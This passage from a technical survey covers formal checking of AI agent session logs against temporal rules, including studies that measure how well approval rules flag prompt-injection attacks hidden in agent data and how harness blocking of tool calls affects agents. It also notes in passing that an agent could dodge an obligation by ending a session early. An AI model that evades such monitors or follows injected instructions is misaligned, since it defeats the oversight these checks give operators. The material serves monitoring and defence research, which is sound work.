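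Each of the five rules requires an approval before one class of risky action. The paper calls the rules obligations, but they are not pending obligations in the sense used above, because nothing has to happen later. Any earlier approval in the same session satisfies them, whatever the user approved. The table gives each rule's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions meant to divert the agent from its task are hidden in its data. These sessions come from GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

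| Risky action | Examples | Successful attacks flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible change | delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removal of a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Financial commitment | transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Export of data | send, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Change to a device or setting | set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

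In total, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign sessions. Because the benign sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of benign sessions flagged is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call.

Models other than GPT-4o show the same pattern. Across 22 sets of recordings from different models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign sessions.

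STAC contains 483 recorded attacks, each of which ends in a harmful call after a series of calls that look harmless on their own. The rules flagged that last call in 347 of them (71.8%). Four programs returned the same 347: MonPoly, its formally verified version, an independently developed monitor and a program written for the study. Their agreement makes a bug in the evaluation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the conversion, because all four read the same converted events. The 136 attacks the rules missed all ended in an action outside the five classes.

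The third benchmark, R-Judge, has 571 labelled records. The rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in the text, such as bad advice or leaked private information, and does not appear in the sequence of calls.

All five rules are safety properties, for the same reason as the refund rule. The study is therefore evidence about what agent logs contain, but not about how well eventualities can be checked.

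Even as a test of safety rules, the evaluation by Kekatos and colleagues depends heavily on the logs. The AgentDojo sessions contain no approvals, so the rule "no risky action without an earlier approval" reduces to "no risky action". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign sessions, because ordinary banking tasks involve payments too.

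False alarms fell where the logs contained data that a rule could use. On the banking tasks, the general rule on payments flagged 44.0% of benign sessions and 79.2% of successful attacks. A new rule that fires only if the payee does not appear in the account data the agent has already retrieved flagged 24.0% of benign sessions and 70.0% of successful attacks. There were only 25 benign banking sessions from GPT-4o, but in the same comparison on 700 benign sessions from many models, the new rule removed a false alarm in 75 sessions and added none.

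### Missing fields and missing approvals

The authors then counted how often each benchmark recorded what such rules need:

| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| timestamps | none | none | none |
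| state before and after a call | none | none | none |

These logs have no timestamps, so they can't be used to check rules with deadlines, such as "every opened ticket is closed within 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test timed rules. On those logs, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after the user's consent and reported a violation for one made 48 hours after. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but not how often real agents break it.

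Better parsing would not recover the approvals. Each AgentDojo session has only one user message, which states the task, so the user never gets a turn to approve anything. STAC sessions average 2.61 user turns. A loose keyword search of the users' messages raised the number of sessions with approval language from 6 to 70, but the user clearly granted permission before the harmful call in only 3.

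τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, served as a control. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data. A keyword search found a customer message giving permission before such a change in 1,039 of the 1,980 sessions (52.5%), or about 59% of the sessions that contain a change. In the rest of those sessions, the agent may not have asked, or the search may have missed the confirmation. τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

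The comparison shows that an approval field is useless if the user has no opportunity to approve. Likewise, if an agent cannot notify the customer, the eventuality F notify will fail in every session, regardless of the log format.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event:

- time, session and actor;
- tool, action, object and recipient;
- source of the data, and whether that source is trusted;
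- identifier of the approval;
- state before the action and state after it.

The study argues that the harness already has all of this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it adds little overhead. For the ticket rule, the most useful fields are the object, which identifies the ticket, and the state after the action, which shows whether the ticket really closed. The schema has no end-of-session marker because the study's own rules don't need one, but checking eventualities does require it.

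The log needs fields for source and trust because a check that takes logged text as true can give the wrong result. This problem disappeared in the reported tests once the check accepted a value only from the result of a lookup the agent had issued. Applying that rule requires a log that links every result to its call.

### Errors in tool names

The verdicts depend on the classes assigned to tools, so Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand and compared the keyword method's classes with those labels. Of the classes the method assigned, 90% were correct (precision 0.90), and it found 84% of the classes assigned by hand (recall 0.84).

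Validation had already revealed two errors. The first was that the keyword "ack", intended for acknowledgements, also matched "slack" in tools such as invite_user_to_slack, so 595 calls counted as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of its session. The second was that read-only tools counted as approvals or payments because their names contained words like "transaction". Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%. On the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, the first correction alone raised it from 40.3% to 63.9%.

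These corrections were made after results had been seen, so the exact figures call for caution. The paper also repeats the AgentDojo analysis with three other ways of assigning tools to classes. Depending on the assignment, the rules flagged between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful attacks and between 26.0% and 43.9% of benign sessions.

Errors like the "ack" one affect eventualities too, because one false notification makes F notify true, just as one false approval makes O approve true from then on. Keyword errors also repeat across sessions. If the keyword list misses a company's tool for closing tickets, every session that relies on that tool will fail the ticket rule. A hand-written table of tool names is safer than keywords and usually feasible, since all of AgentDojo has only 68 distinct tools.

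### Atoms judged by a language model

Some atoms depend on meaning, such as whether a message tells the customer that the refund has gone through. The tool name doesn't show this, and a text pattern will miss unusual wordings. A developer can give the event to a language model and use its answer as the value of the atom. That answer is an estimate, although the checker still evaluates the formula exactly.

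*VEPA* (2026), a system of guardrails for agents, takes some precautions when it uses a model to convert a session into a typed event. Its prompt restricts the model to a fixed list of fields and values, requires "unknown" where the log doesn't support a value, and forbids inferring consent or authorisation without positive evidence. The prompt asks for only one event per session, so the output doesn't show the order of events. To check an eventuality, the model would have to label every position in the session. If the model finds p at no position but marks p "unknown" at one or more, the verdict on F p should also be "unknown".

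Small error rates add up over a session. Suppose p never happens in a 50-event session, and the model wrongly reports p at each event with probability 1%. If the errors are independent, the model makes none with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the check falsely reports F p as fulfilled in about 39% of such sessions. With 200 events, the figure is about 87%.

Missed events matter less for F p. If p happens once and the model misses it with probability 5%, F p wrongly fails in at most 5% of sessions. An eventuality check therefore errs more often by passing sessions that should fail. For a prohibition such as G ¬p, the same false reports would cause false alarms in 39% of clean sessions. People would probably notice that problem because they investigate alarms, but few companies review the sessions that pass.

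For a response rule such as G(search → F cite), the risk of a wrong pass depends on how many events follow the last uncited search. If that search is the first of 50 events, any of the 49 later events could be falsely reported as a citation, and the rule wrongly passes about 39% of the time. If only two events follow the search, the figure is about 2%. A search falsely reported at the last event makes the session wrongly fail, because no citation can follow it.

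Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that mislabels a standard phrase once will probably mislabel it again. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 events, the share of sessions that falsely satisfy F p can range from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same sessions, to 50%, if no session has more than one. A company can measure this share by having people label a sample of whole sessions.

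Having a model judge the same trace several times and combining the answers reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a misreading that all the calls share. Elkoussy and Perez combined five separate calls per trace, and they used this judge only to test a deterministic atom. That atom is true if every identifier, file path and number in the agent's answer also appears in some tool result.

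Reducing the number of events the model has to judge helps more. Keeping the false-pass rate for a 50-event session at 1% would require the model to make no more than about one error in 5,000 events. If the program first selects the messages sent to the customer and finds three, a 1% error rate per message gives a false-pass rate of about 3%.

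## How is a formula evaluated on a finished log?

Once a program has evaluated the atoms at every position of a trace, it can calculate the verdict on any LTLf formula built from them. Four common methods are direct recursion, a backward table, an automaton and formula rewriting. They all give the same verdict on a finished log, but they differ in how much computation they need and in what they can report about an unfinished run. The examples start with the simple form of the ticket rule, G(open → F close), whose atoms don't distinguish between tickets.

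### Direct recursion

The truth conditions for LTLf translate directly into a recursive function. To evaluate F φ at position i, the function evaluates φ at i, i + 1 and so on, until φ is true or the log ends. For G φ, it checks the same positions until φ is false or the log ends.

On the support session, the function checks whether open is true at each of the seven positions and finds that it is at 0 and 2. Searching from position 0, it finds a closing at position 5 after six checks. Searching from position 2, it finds the same closing after four checks. The rule holds, and the evaluation takes 17 checks in total.

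This method repeats work, because both searches covered positions 2 to 5. The repetition is worst for G(p → F q) when p is true at every event and q only at the last. On 50 events, the search for q then takes 50 checks from the first position, 49 from the second and so on, for a total of 1,275. Each further level of nested operators can multiply the number of checks by the trace length again. The repetition hardly matters for short sessions and simple rules, and the code is easy to compare with the definitions.

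### A backward table

The repetition disappears if the program stores each result. It makes a table with one row for each subformula and one column for each position, and fills the columns from right to left. Let n be the number of events, so that column n lies just after the last one. The recurrences are:

(F φ)[i] = φ[i] ∨ (F φ)[i + 1], with (F φ)[n] = false  
(G φ)[i] = φ[i] ∧ (G φ)[i + 1], with (G φ)[n] = true  
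(φ U ψ)[i] = ψ[i] ∨ (φ[i] ∧ (φ U ψ)[i + 1]), with (φ U ψ)[n] = false

The values in column n have the same effect as strong and weak next. For the support session, the table looks like this (T for true, – for false):

| Subformula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | T | – | T | – | – | – | – |
| close | – | – | – | – | – | T | – |
| F close | T | T | T | T | T | T | – |
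| open → F close | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| G(open → F close) | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |

The verdict is in the bottom-left cell. G(p → F q) also has five subformulas, so a trace of 50 events needs 250 cells, which the program fills in one pass, checking q once at each position. In general, the running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. If only the verdict matters, the program can keep just the column it is filling and the one to its right.

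Shadow's *Finite-trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTLf)*, the documentation of a checker for agent traces, describes this algorithm and says a plain Python version is fast enough for traces of 5 to 100 turns. Its treatment of the next operator, X, shows why a company should test a checker on very short traces. The rule "call tool A exactly once" becomes F A ∧ G(A → X G ¬A). If the only call to A is the last event, there is no next event, so X G ¬A is false under the standard truth conditions used here, and the session fails. Shadow instead evaluates G ¬A in the empty column after the last event, where it is true, so the session passes. If the rule uses weak next, A → N G ¬A, the session passes under the standard truth conditions too.

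Past operators need a pass in the other direction, from left to right, with (O φ)[i] = φ[i] ∨ (O φ)[i − 1] and O φ taken as false before the first event. For the refund rule, the program first fills the row for O approve, which is true from position 3 on, and then fills the row for G from right to left.

### Compilation to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a fixed set of states and moves from one to the next as it reads each event. Some states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last event. The ticket rule needs two states:

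```
                 open
  → ((clear)) ──────────→ (pending)
        ↑                     │
        └────── close ────────┘
```

The automaton starts in "clear", the accepting state. Events that neither open nor close a ticket leave the state unchanged. If one event both opens and closes a ticket, the automaton ends up in "clear", because a close in the present event satisfies F close.

On the support session, open(A) moves the automaton to "pending", where it stays through the lookup, the second opening, the approval and the refund. Then close(B) moves it back to "clear". It is still in "clear" after the final answer, so it accepts the session. If the log had stopped after the refund, the automaton would have rejected it.

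The same automaton can produce the four verdicts for an unfinished run. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) labels an accepting state "permanently true" if every state reachable from it is accepting, and "currently true" otherwise. It labels non-accepting states "permanently false" or "currently false" in the same way. In the ticket automaton, each state can reach the other, so no verdict is permanent. The refund rule's automaton has three states: no approval yet (currently true), approved (permanently true) and violated (permanently false).

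Reading an event takes one table lookup, but constructing the automaton can take a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential, roughly 2^(2^m) for a formula of size m. The usual explanation is that a nondeterministic automaton needs up to 2^m states, one for each set of subformulas that might turn out true. A deterministic automaton has to track all of these possibilities at once, so each of its states corresponds to a set of such sets.

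In practice, rules usually need far fewer states. The ticket rule has size 5, and 2^(2^5) is about 4.3 billion, but two states are enough. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which the smallest deterministic automata tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones built by existing tools, even though deterministic automata have a worse theoretical bound.

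Joining many rules into one formula can produce a large automaton. A checklist of ten items in any order, F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀, needs 1,024 states, one for each set of items already seen, and a checklist of 20 items needs more than a million. The combined automaton is unnecessary on a finished log, because a conjunction is true exactly when each part is true, so one two-state automaton per item gives the same answer. During a run, joining the rules can help detect that two rules can no longer both be satisfied, even though each still could be on its own.

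Rules with only past operators have a better bound, because their automata are at most singly exponential in size. De Giacomo notes that this helps only if the author writes the rule in past form from the start.

### When a monitor needs no automaton

The backward table evaluates every LTLf formula on a finished log without an automaton. On an unfinished log, it gives only the formula's value on the trace so far, so a monitor must also check whether a continuation could change that value. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check is unnecessary for some formulas.

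Their proof uses Kupferman and Vardi's notion of an informative trace, which contains all the evidence needed to establish a formula. A trace whose only event satisfies p is informative for F p. Over infinite runs, F(p ∧ (X q ∨ X ¬q)) means the same as F p, because a next event always exists and q is either true or false there. The one-event trace is also a good prefix for this longer formula, but it isn't informative for it, because the formula refers to a next event that the trace doesn't contain. A program that only evaluated the longer formula on the trace would not report that the verdict is settled.

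A co-safety formula is "intentionally co-safe" if all its good prefixes are informative. A safety formula is "intentionally safe" if all its bad prefixes are informative for its negation. Brunello and colleagues prove two theorems about these formulas:

- For an intentionally co-safe formula, the three-valued monitor reports "true" exactly when the trace is informative for the formula. For an intentionally safe one, it reports "false" exactly when the trace is informative for the negation. Either test takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula.
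- Over finite traces, every formula F ψ in which ψ has only past operators is intentionally co-safe, and every such G ψ is intentionally safe.

Both F notify and the refund rule, G(refund → O approve), have the required form. A program can therefore evaluate the refund rule after each event and report a permanent violation as soon as the rule is false. Over infinite runs, some formulas of these forms don't qualify. The paper shows that a program can check whether a given formula of these forms qualifies using polynomial space, whereas the best known method for all of LTL needs exponential space.

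The theorems don't apply to the ticket rule, but its version with an explicit end event has the form G ψ, so evaluating that version after each event is enough.

### Formula rewriting

Progression rewrites the formula after each event so that what remains is exactly what the rest of the trace must satisfy. An atom becomes true or false, and the program rewrites the two sides of "and" and "or" separately. With φ′ for the rewritten form of φ, the temporal operators change as follows:

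| Formula | After an event with more to come | After the last event |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ | false |
| N φ | φ | true |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ | φ′ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ | φ′ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ′ |

Let R stand for the ticket rule, G(open → F close). After open(A), the formula becomes F close ∧ R, which is one pending obligation and the original rule. The lookup doesn't change the formula. After open(B), it becomes F close ∧ F close ∧ R, and the program removes the duplicate F close. After close(B), only R is left, and R becomes true at the final answer.

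The remaining formula therefore also serves as a list of pending obligations, which the other methods don't provide in readable form. However, Winkler and colleagues note that without simplification, each step can double the size of the formula. If the program simplifies well, only finitely many different formulas can appear, and each corresponds to a state of the automaton. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) proves that even when the rewritten formula is exponentially larger than the original, its smallest automaton is no larger than the original's.

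To get the four verdicts during a run, Winkler and colleagues rewrite the formula twice at each event, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the formula is currently true. If it is, the program tests whether any continuation could make the second result false. If it isn't, the program tests whether any continuation could make the second result true. This test can be slow, and it took 62% of the running time on average in their experiments.

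Some systems don't test whether any continuation can satisfy the remaining formula. Xiao and colleagues report a permanent violation only when that formula simplifies to false, and they acknowledge that the report can come late. For example, no continuation can satisfy F close(A) ∧ G ¬close(A), but neither half is false by itself. The delay doesn't matter on a finished log, because the last event reduces every formula to true or false.

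Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on 3,637 formula-trace pairs from business process logs, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. Each formula was a conjunction of Declare constraints that a program had extracted from the log.

| Method | Pairs completed | Median time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton (Spot library) | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

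The parallel version starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is built. Nearly all the automaton's timeouts happened during construction. These tests were harder than checking finished agent logs because they used large conjunctions and required one of the four verdicts after every event. For a single rule on a finished log, the backward table is usually the simplest choice. An automaton is worth building when the same small rule runs over many sessions or while a session is still in progress.

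### Rules about individual tickets

All four methods pass the support session on G(open → F close), because close(B) fulfils the obligation from open(A) as well. The version with a ticket variable, G(open(x) → F close(x)) for every ticket x, fails. By eager instantiation, the checker expands it into one copy for A and one for B. The copy for B is true. The backward table for A shows the failure:

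| Subformula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open(A) | T | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| close(A) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| F close(A) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| open(A) → F close(A) | – | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| G(open(A) → F close(A)) | – | T | T | T | T | T | T |

With progression, the formula that remains after close(B) still contains F close(A), which becomes false at the last event.

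Expansion multiplies the work by the number of values. A rule with two variables needs a copy for every pair, so 50 tickets and 40 employees give 2,000 copies. A program can check the ticket rule without copies, because each event changes the state of only one ticket. It reads the log once, however many tickets there are, adding x to a set of open tickets at open(x) and removing it at close(x), then reports any tickets left in the set.

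"For some" expands into "or" instead of "and", so a "for some" rule is false if no suitable value appears in the trace. The result also depends on where the values come from. For example, if the company wants every ticket the customer mentions to be closed, the list must come from the customer's messages, because a list taken from the open calls would miss a ticket opened last week.

During a run, new tickets can appear at any time, so a monitor that covers all possible continuations must allow for values that haven't appeared yet. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, give an example with a shopping agent. The rule requires the agent to always keep the cheapest concert ticket offered so far and to end with a particular ticket costing 100 euros. Once the agent holds a ticket for 95 euros, no continuation can satisfy the rule.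 A checker that evaluates only the trace so far wouldn't detect this until the end.

Detecting it early requires reasoning about prices as well as time, and with general arithmetic no algorithm can do this for every formula. Gianola and colleagues therefore identify restricted classes of formulas for which an algorithm can. Winkler and colleagues tried 36 arithmetic examples. Progression completed 32 of them, and their automaton method completed 19. Checking a finished log avoids the problem because the program only compares prices that are in the log.

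### First-order monitors

A first-order monitor works with variables directly instead of copying the formula. MonPoly, which Kekatos and colleagues used in their replay of recorded attacks, takes rules written in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means rules can contain variables such as x, and "metric" means operators can have time limits. For each subformula, the monitor keeps a table of the values that make it true. The user gives MonPoly the violation to look for, and it returns the values and positions at which the violation occurs.

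MonPoly accepts a future operator only if it has an upper time limit. The monitor reads events in order and evaluates the formula at each position as soon as it can, so the wait for later events must have a limit. It accepts "close(x) within 24 hours" but rejects plain F close(x), for which no waiting time would be enough. MonPoly therefore can't check the eventualities central to this subject in their original form, even when the log is complete.

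One solution is to add a deadline, which changes the rule. The other is to look backwards from an explicit end event. This needs the past operator S ("since"), where φ S ψ is true if ψ happened at some point and φ has held at every event after it. A ticket is still open when ¬close(x) S open(x) is true, so the rule becomes

G(end → ¬∃x. (¬close(x) S open(x)))

On the support session with an end event at position 7, the inner formula is true for A because no closing of A follows open(A), and false for B because B is closed at position 5. MonPoly would report a violation at position 7 with x = A. The formula gives the same verdict as the original rule on a finished session, and it handles reopened tickets correctly because it depends on the latest opening.

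The rewritten rule also works in engines without future operators. DejaVu evaluates first-order rules about the past and represents sets of values as binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for true-or-false functions. Kekatos and colleagues used DejaVu only for rules without time limits, because time limits need a separate extension. VeriMon covers the same kind of rules as MonPoly, but its core has a machine-checked proof of correctness, which makes it the better choice when someone may challenge the verdict.

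Gianola and colleagues point out that predicates in MonPoly and DejaVu describe events, not lasting facts. If the log records a ticket's priority only when the agent opens the ticket, the monitor no longer has that priority at the next event. A rule such as "every urgent ticket is closed" must therefore refer back to the opening, for example with O open(x, urgent).

### Deadlines

A deadline can count events or measure time. "After a refund, notify the customer within three events" can be written in plain LTLf:

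G(refund → X(notify ∨ X(notify ∨ X notify)))

The formula grows with the limit, so a limit of 100 events would need 100 nested operators. Computing the distance to the next notification in a backward pass is easier. The distance d[i] is 0 if the event at i is a notification and d[i + 1] + 1 otherwise, with d[n] = ∞. The program checks that d[i] ≤ 3 at every refund, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the limit. In the support session, d[4] = ∞ at the refund, so the rule fails.

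The session has only two events after the refund, so there is no third event to check. Because the formula uses strong next, it fails, which is right if the agent had to notify the customer before finishing. With weak next it would pass, and an agent could avoid the obligation by ending the session quickly.

For a limit in clock time, the program works backwards through the log and keeps the timestamp of the next relevant event instead of the distance to it. "Every opened ticket is closed within 24 hours" holds if, for each opening, the next closing of the same ticket comes at most 24 hours later. Limits in clock time and limits in events can give very different results, because an agent can make three calls in two seconds or wait an hour for one. A promise to a customer should use clock time, which is what the customer experiences. Limits in events are more useful for controlling how far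 an agent strays from a task.

If the session ends 20 minutes after the agent opened ticket A, the log doesn't cover the remaining 23 hours and 40 minutes before the deadline. The rule has failed if the agent had to close the ticket during the session. If a colleague or a later session may close it, the verdict is "unknown" until the deadline passes. The checker then needs the ticket system's records.

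In the timed tests by Kekatos and colleagues, a renewed consent restarted the 24-hour limit on data exports. Another rule limited commands to a device, and MonPoly reported the third command issued within six hours. Both rules check an action against earlier events, so the verdict is available when the action occurs. If a rule sets a deadline for a future event, a violation also occurs at a definite time, so the rule is a candidate for enforcement during the run.

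### Explaining an absence

When an agent breaks the refund rule, a report can identify the refund at fault, but no single event is at fault when the agent fails to close a ticket. If the report gives only "rule violated" for the unclosed ticket, the reader has to search the whole log.

The backward table contains enough information for a better report. Starting from the false cell at position 0, the program looks for the positions at which the part inside G is false. For ticket A that is position 0, where open(A) is true and F close(A) is false. The program can then report:

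| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule | every opened ticket is closed |
| Ticket | A |
| Obligation began | event 0, open(A) |
| Missing event | close(A) |
| Events searched | 0 to 6 |
| Similar event | event 5, close(B) |
| Session ended with | final answer |

For a response rule without variables, such as G(search → F cite), the unanswered triggers are exactly the searches after the last citation. If the agent searched at events 3, 7 and 12 and cited a source at event 9, only the search at event 12 is unanswered. A rule such as F notify has no trigger, so the obligation begins with the session and the checker looks through the whole trace for a notification.

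Similar events are often the most useful part of the report. A failed call to close ticket A suggests a problem with the tool, and two calls to close B suggest that the agent confused the tickets. If there is no similar event, the agent may have forgotten the task. A program can find similar events by relaxing the missing atom one condition at a time, for example by dropping the ticket number or the requirement that the call succeeded.

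An automaton can explain a failure in another way. The shortest path from its last state to an accepting state gives the shortest list of further events that would have turned the failure into a pass. For the support session, the path for ticket A is one event, close(A), and the path for F notify is one notification. The path is more informative for an ordered checklist. If an agent checked the customer's identity and then stopped, the path is consent followed by the summary. It may leave out other steps the agent needed to take first, such as finding out which summary to send.

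In each report, Xiao and colleagues name the rule and the action involved, and at the end of a session they list every obligation still pending. They also record whether the agent or its environment broke the rule's conditions. This matters when a required action never happened, because an agent can't close a ticket while the ticket system is down. If the company wants to excuse such cases, it should write the exception into the rule, so that a reader can distinguish an excused failure from an ordinary pass.

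## Which systems check agent sessions this way, and what have they found?

At least six systems check agent traces against temporal rules. Two of them, AgentLTL and ContrAgent, have experiments on thousands of sessions, while the other four have small demonstrations or no published measurements. Most of the results concern safety rules or the order of calls. None of the results show how often agents end a session without meeting an obligation that was triggered, so the evidence on eventualities is indirect.

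### AgentLTL's compliance score

In AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, a procedure is a list of constraints, each with a weight. The checker evaluates every constraint on the finished trace and can also use totals for the session, such as the number of tokens. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

Elkoussy and Perez print one run in full. The agent gets three numbers from tool_a, applies tool_b to each and adds up the results with tool_d. The procedure has six constraints with a total weight of 17:

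| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| the agent calls tool_a | 2 |
| the agent calls tool_d | 2 |
| the first call to tool_a comes before the first call to tool_d | 3 |
| the first call to tool_b comes before the first call to tool_d | 4 |
| there are at least three branch calls | 3 |
| there are at least three calls to tool_b | 3 |

The run satisfies all six constraints and scores 1. If the agent had stopped before calling tool_d, it would have failed the second constraint and both ordering constraints, because an ordering constraint fails if either of its tools was never called. That one missing call would lower the score from 1 to 1 − 9/17 ≈ 0.47.

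In the support session, only the refund rule holds, so a company that gives its three rules equal weight gets a score of 1/3. The score would be the same if the agent had left ten tickets open instead of one, because a "for every ticket" rule is a single constraint. A company that wants partial credit has to enter each ticket as a separate constraint. The company is also free to choose the weights, and a session can score 0.9 while violating the most important rule. The checker lists the result for each constraint, and these results are safer to act on than the total.

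Elkoussy and Perez generate their benchmark's constraints from a reference trace and sort them into six layers. The last column below shows how the definition of a bad prefix applies to each layer.

| Layer | What the trace must contain | Weight | When a violation becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 branching | a call to the prescribed tool and none to the forbidden one | 2.0 | at the first call to the forbidden tool |
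| L2 prompt arguments | some call to a tool with arguments taken from the prompt | 1.5 | only when the run ends |
| L3 sequence | all expected calls in order, possibly with others in between | 4.0 | only when the run ends |
| L4 pairs | one tool's call before another's | 3.0 | when the second tool's call comes first |
| L5 counts | exactly n calls to a tool | 3.0 | at call n + 1 |
| L6 exact arguments | a call with exactly the expected arguments, including computed values | 1.0 | at that call, if the rule fixes its position |

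L3, L4 and L5 carry about 73% of the total weight. L6 has the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong.

AgentLTL can also check each proposed call before it executes. This online check is meant to cover only constraints that have a bad prefix. Elkoussy and Perez leave the rest, including eventualities such as F notify, to the offline score.

### Does "every search is cited" depend on order?

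AgentLTL's built-in atom Called has the same value at every position in a session, so the formula G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) accepts a session even if it cites first and searches afterwards.

The built-in ordering tests can't fully check that a citation follows every search. Before(search, cite) compares only the first search with the first citation, so it accepts the trace search, cite, search, in which no citation follows the last search. Another test compares numbered calls, such as the second search with the second citation, but a rule writer doesn't know in advance how many searches there will be. A correct rule needs user-defined predicates for search and cite, each true only at events that call that tool.

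This problem doesn't affect the benchmark results, because the six layers test only occurrence, ordering, arguments and counts, and use no temporal operators. So the benchmark has no response rules of the form "every a is followed by b".

### Seven models under three settings

The benchmark has 12 templates, each a procedure with loops, branches or lists. The tools do integer arithmetic and have uninformative names, so the agent has to follow the prompt. In one template, the agent calls tool_a on 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. The first two calls return 2 and 5, so with a target of 10, the agent should stop after the second call, when the total is 2 + 10 = 12.

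Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models in three settings:

- In the baseline, the agent runs freely and the checker scores the finished trace.
- Under block-and-warn, the harness refuses a violating call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- Under soft-block, the harness also refuses the call, and it ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

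Six runs of each template at each of five difficulty levels give 360 runs per model and setting, or 7,560 in total.

| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
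| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

In the baseline, every model did worst on the sequence layer, with pass rates from 11.1% to 68.6%. A model with a low pass rate there can still do good work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the sequence checks but gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs. Elkoussy and Perez think many of these failures come from agents skipping retrieval steps or making calls in parallel when the procedure lists them one after another. Making independent calls in parallel does no harm, but the sequence rule still rejects it because the rule is based on a single reference trace.

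Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It lowered the share of correct answers for five, according to Elkoussy and Perez's table, although their text says it improves accuracy for most models. Average accuracy still rose, but only by about two percentage points, because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven.

L2 comes closest to measuring eventualities, because it requires only that certain calls occur at some point. Baseline pass rates on it ranged from 74.1% to 100%. Block-and-warn lowered the pass rate for six of the seven models, and soft-block lowered it for all seven. For Kimi-K2.6, the rate fell from 98.8% to 93.8% under block-and-warn and to 74.3% under soft-block. Refusing calls made most of these agents less likely to complete their required calls. For soft-block, an obvious reason is that an agent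 can't make its remaining calls once the harness has ended the run.

### What did the online check stop?

Layers L2 and L3 account for 61,111 and 62,811 of the roughly 135,000 interventions in the block-and-warn runs, although they should not have triggered any in the online check because, as defined, they have no bad prefixes. L4's constraints do have bad prefixes, but that layer had no interventions.

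The appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because its pseudocode appends the proposed call to the trace and passes the result to a function, `violated`, that it never defines. Part of the explanation for L3 may be that the label covers more than one kind of constraint. In the printed run above, the L3 constraint is "tool_b before tool_d", and calling tool_d first violates it permanently. The pseudocode also stops at the first violated constraint it finds, so interventions at L2 and L3 could have hidden some at L4.

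The L2 check probably compares the arguments of the proposed call with the expected ones. That would replace "some call to this tool has these arguments" with "every call to this tool has these arguments", which is a safety property. It is less likely that the check counts any requirement the agent hasn't met yet as a violation, because it would then have stopped nearly every early call by every model. Instead, a single model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, caused about 47,000 of the L2 interventions and 49,000 of those at L3.

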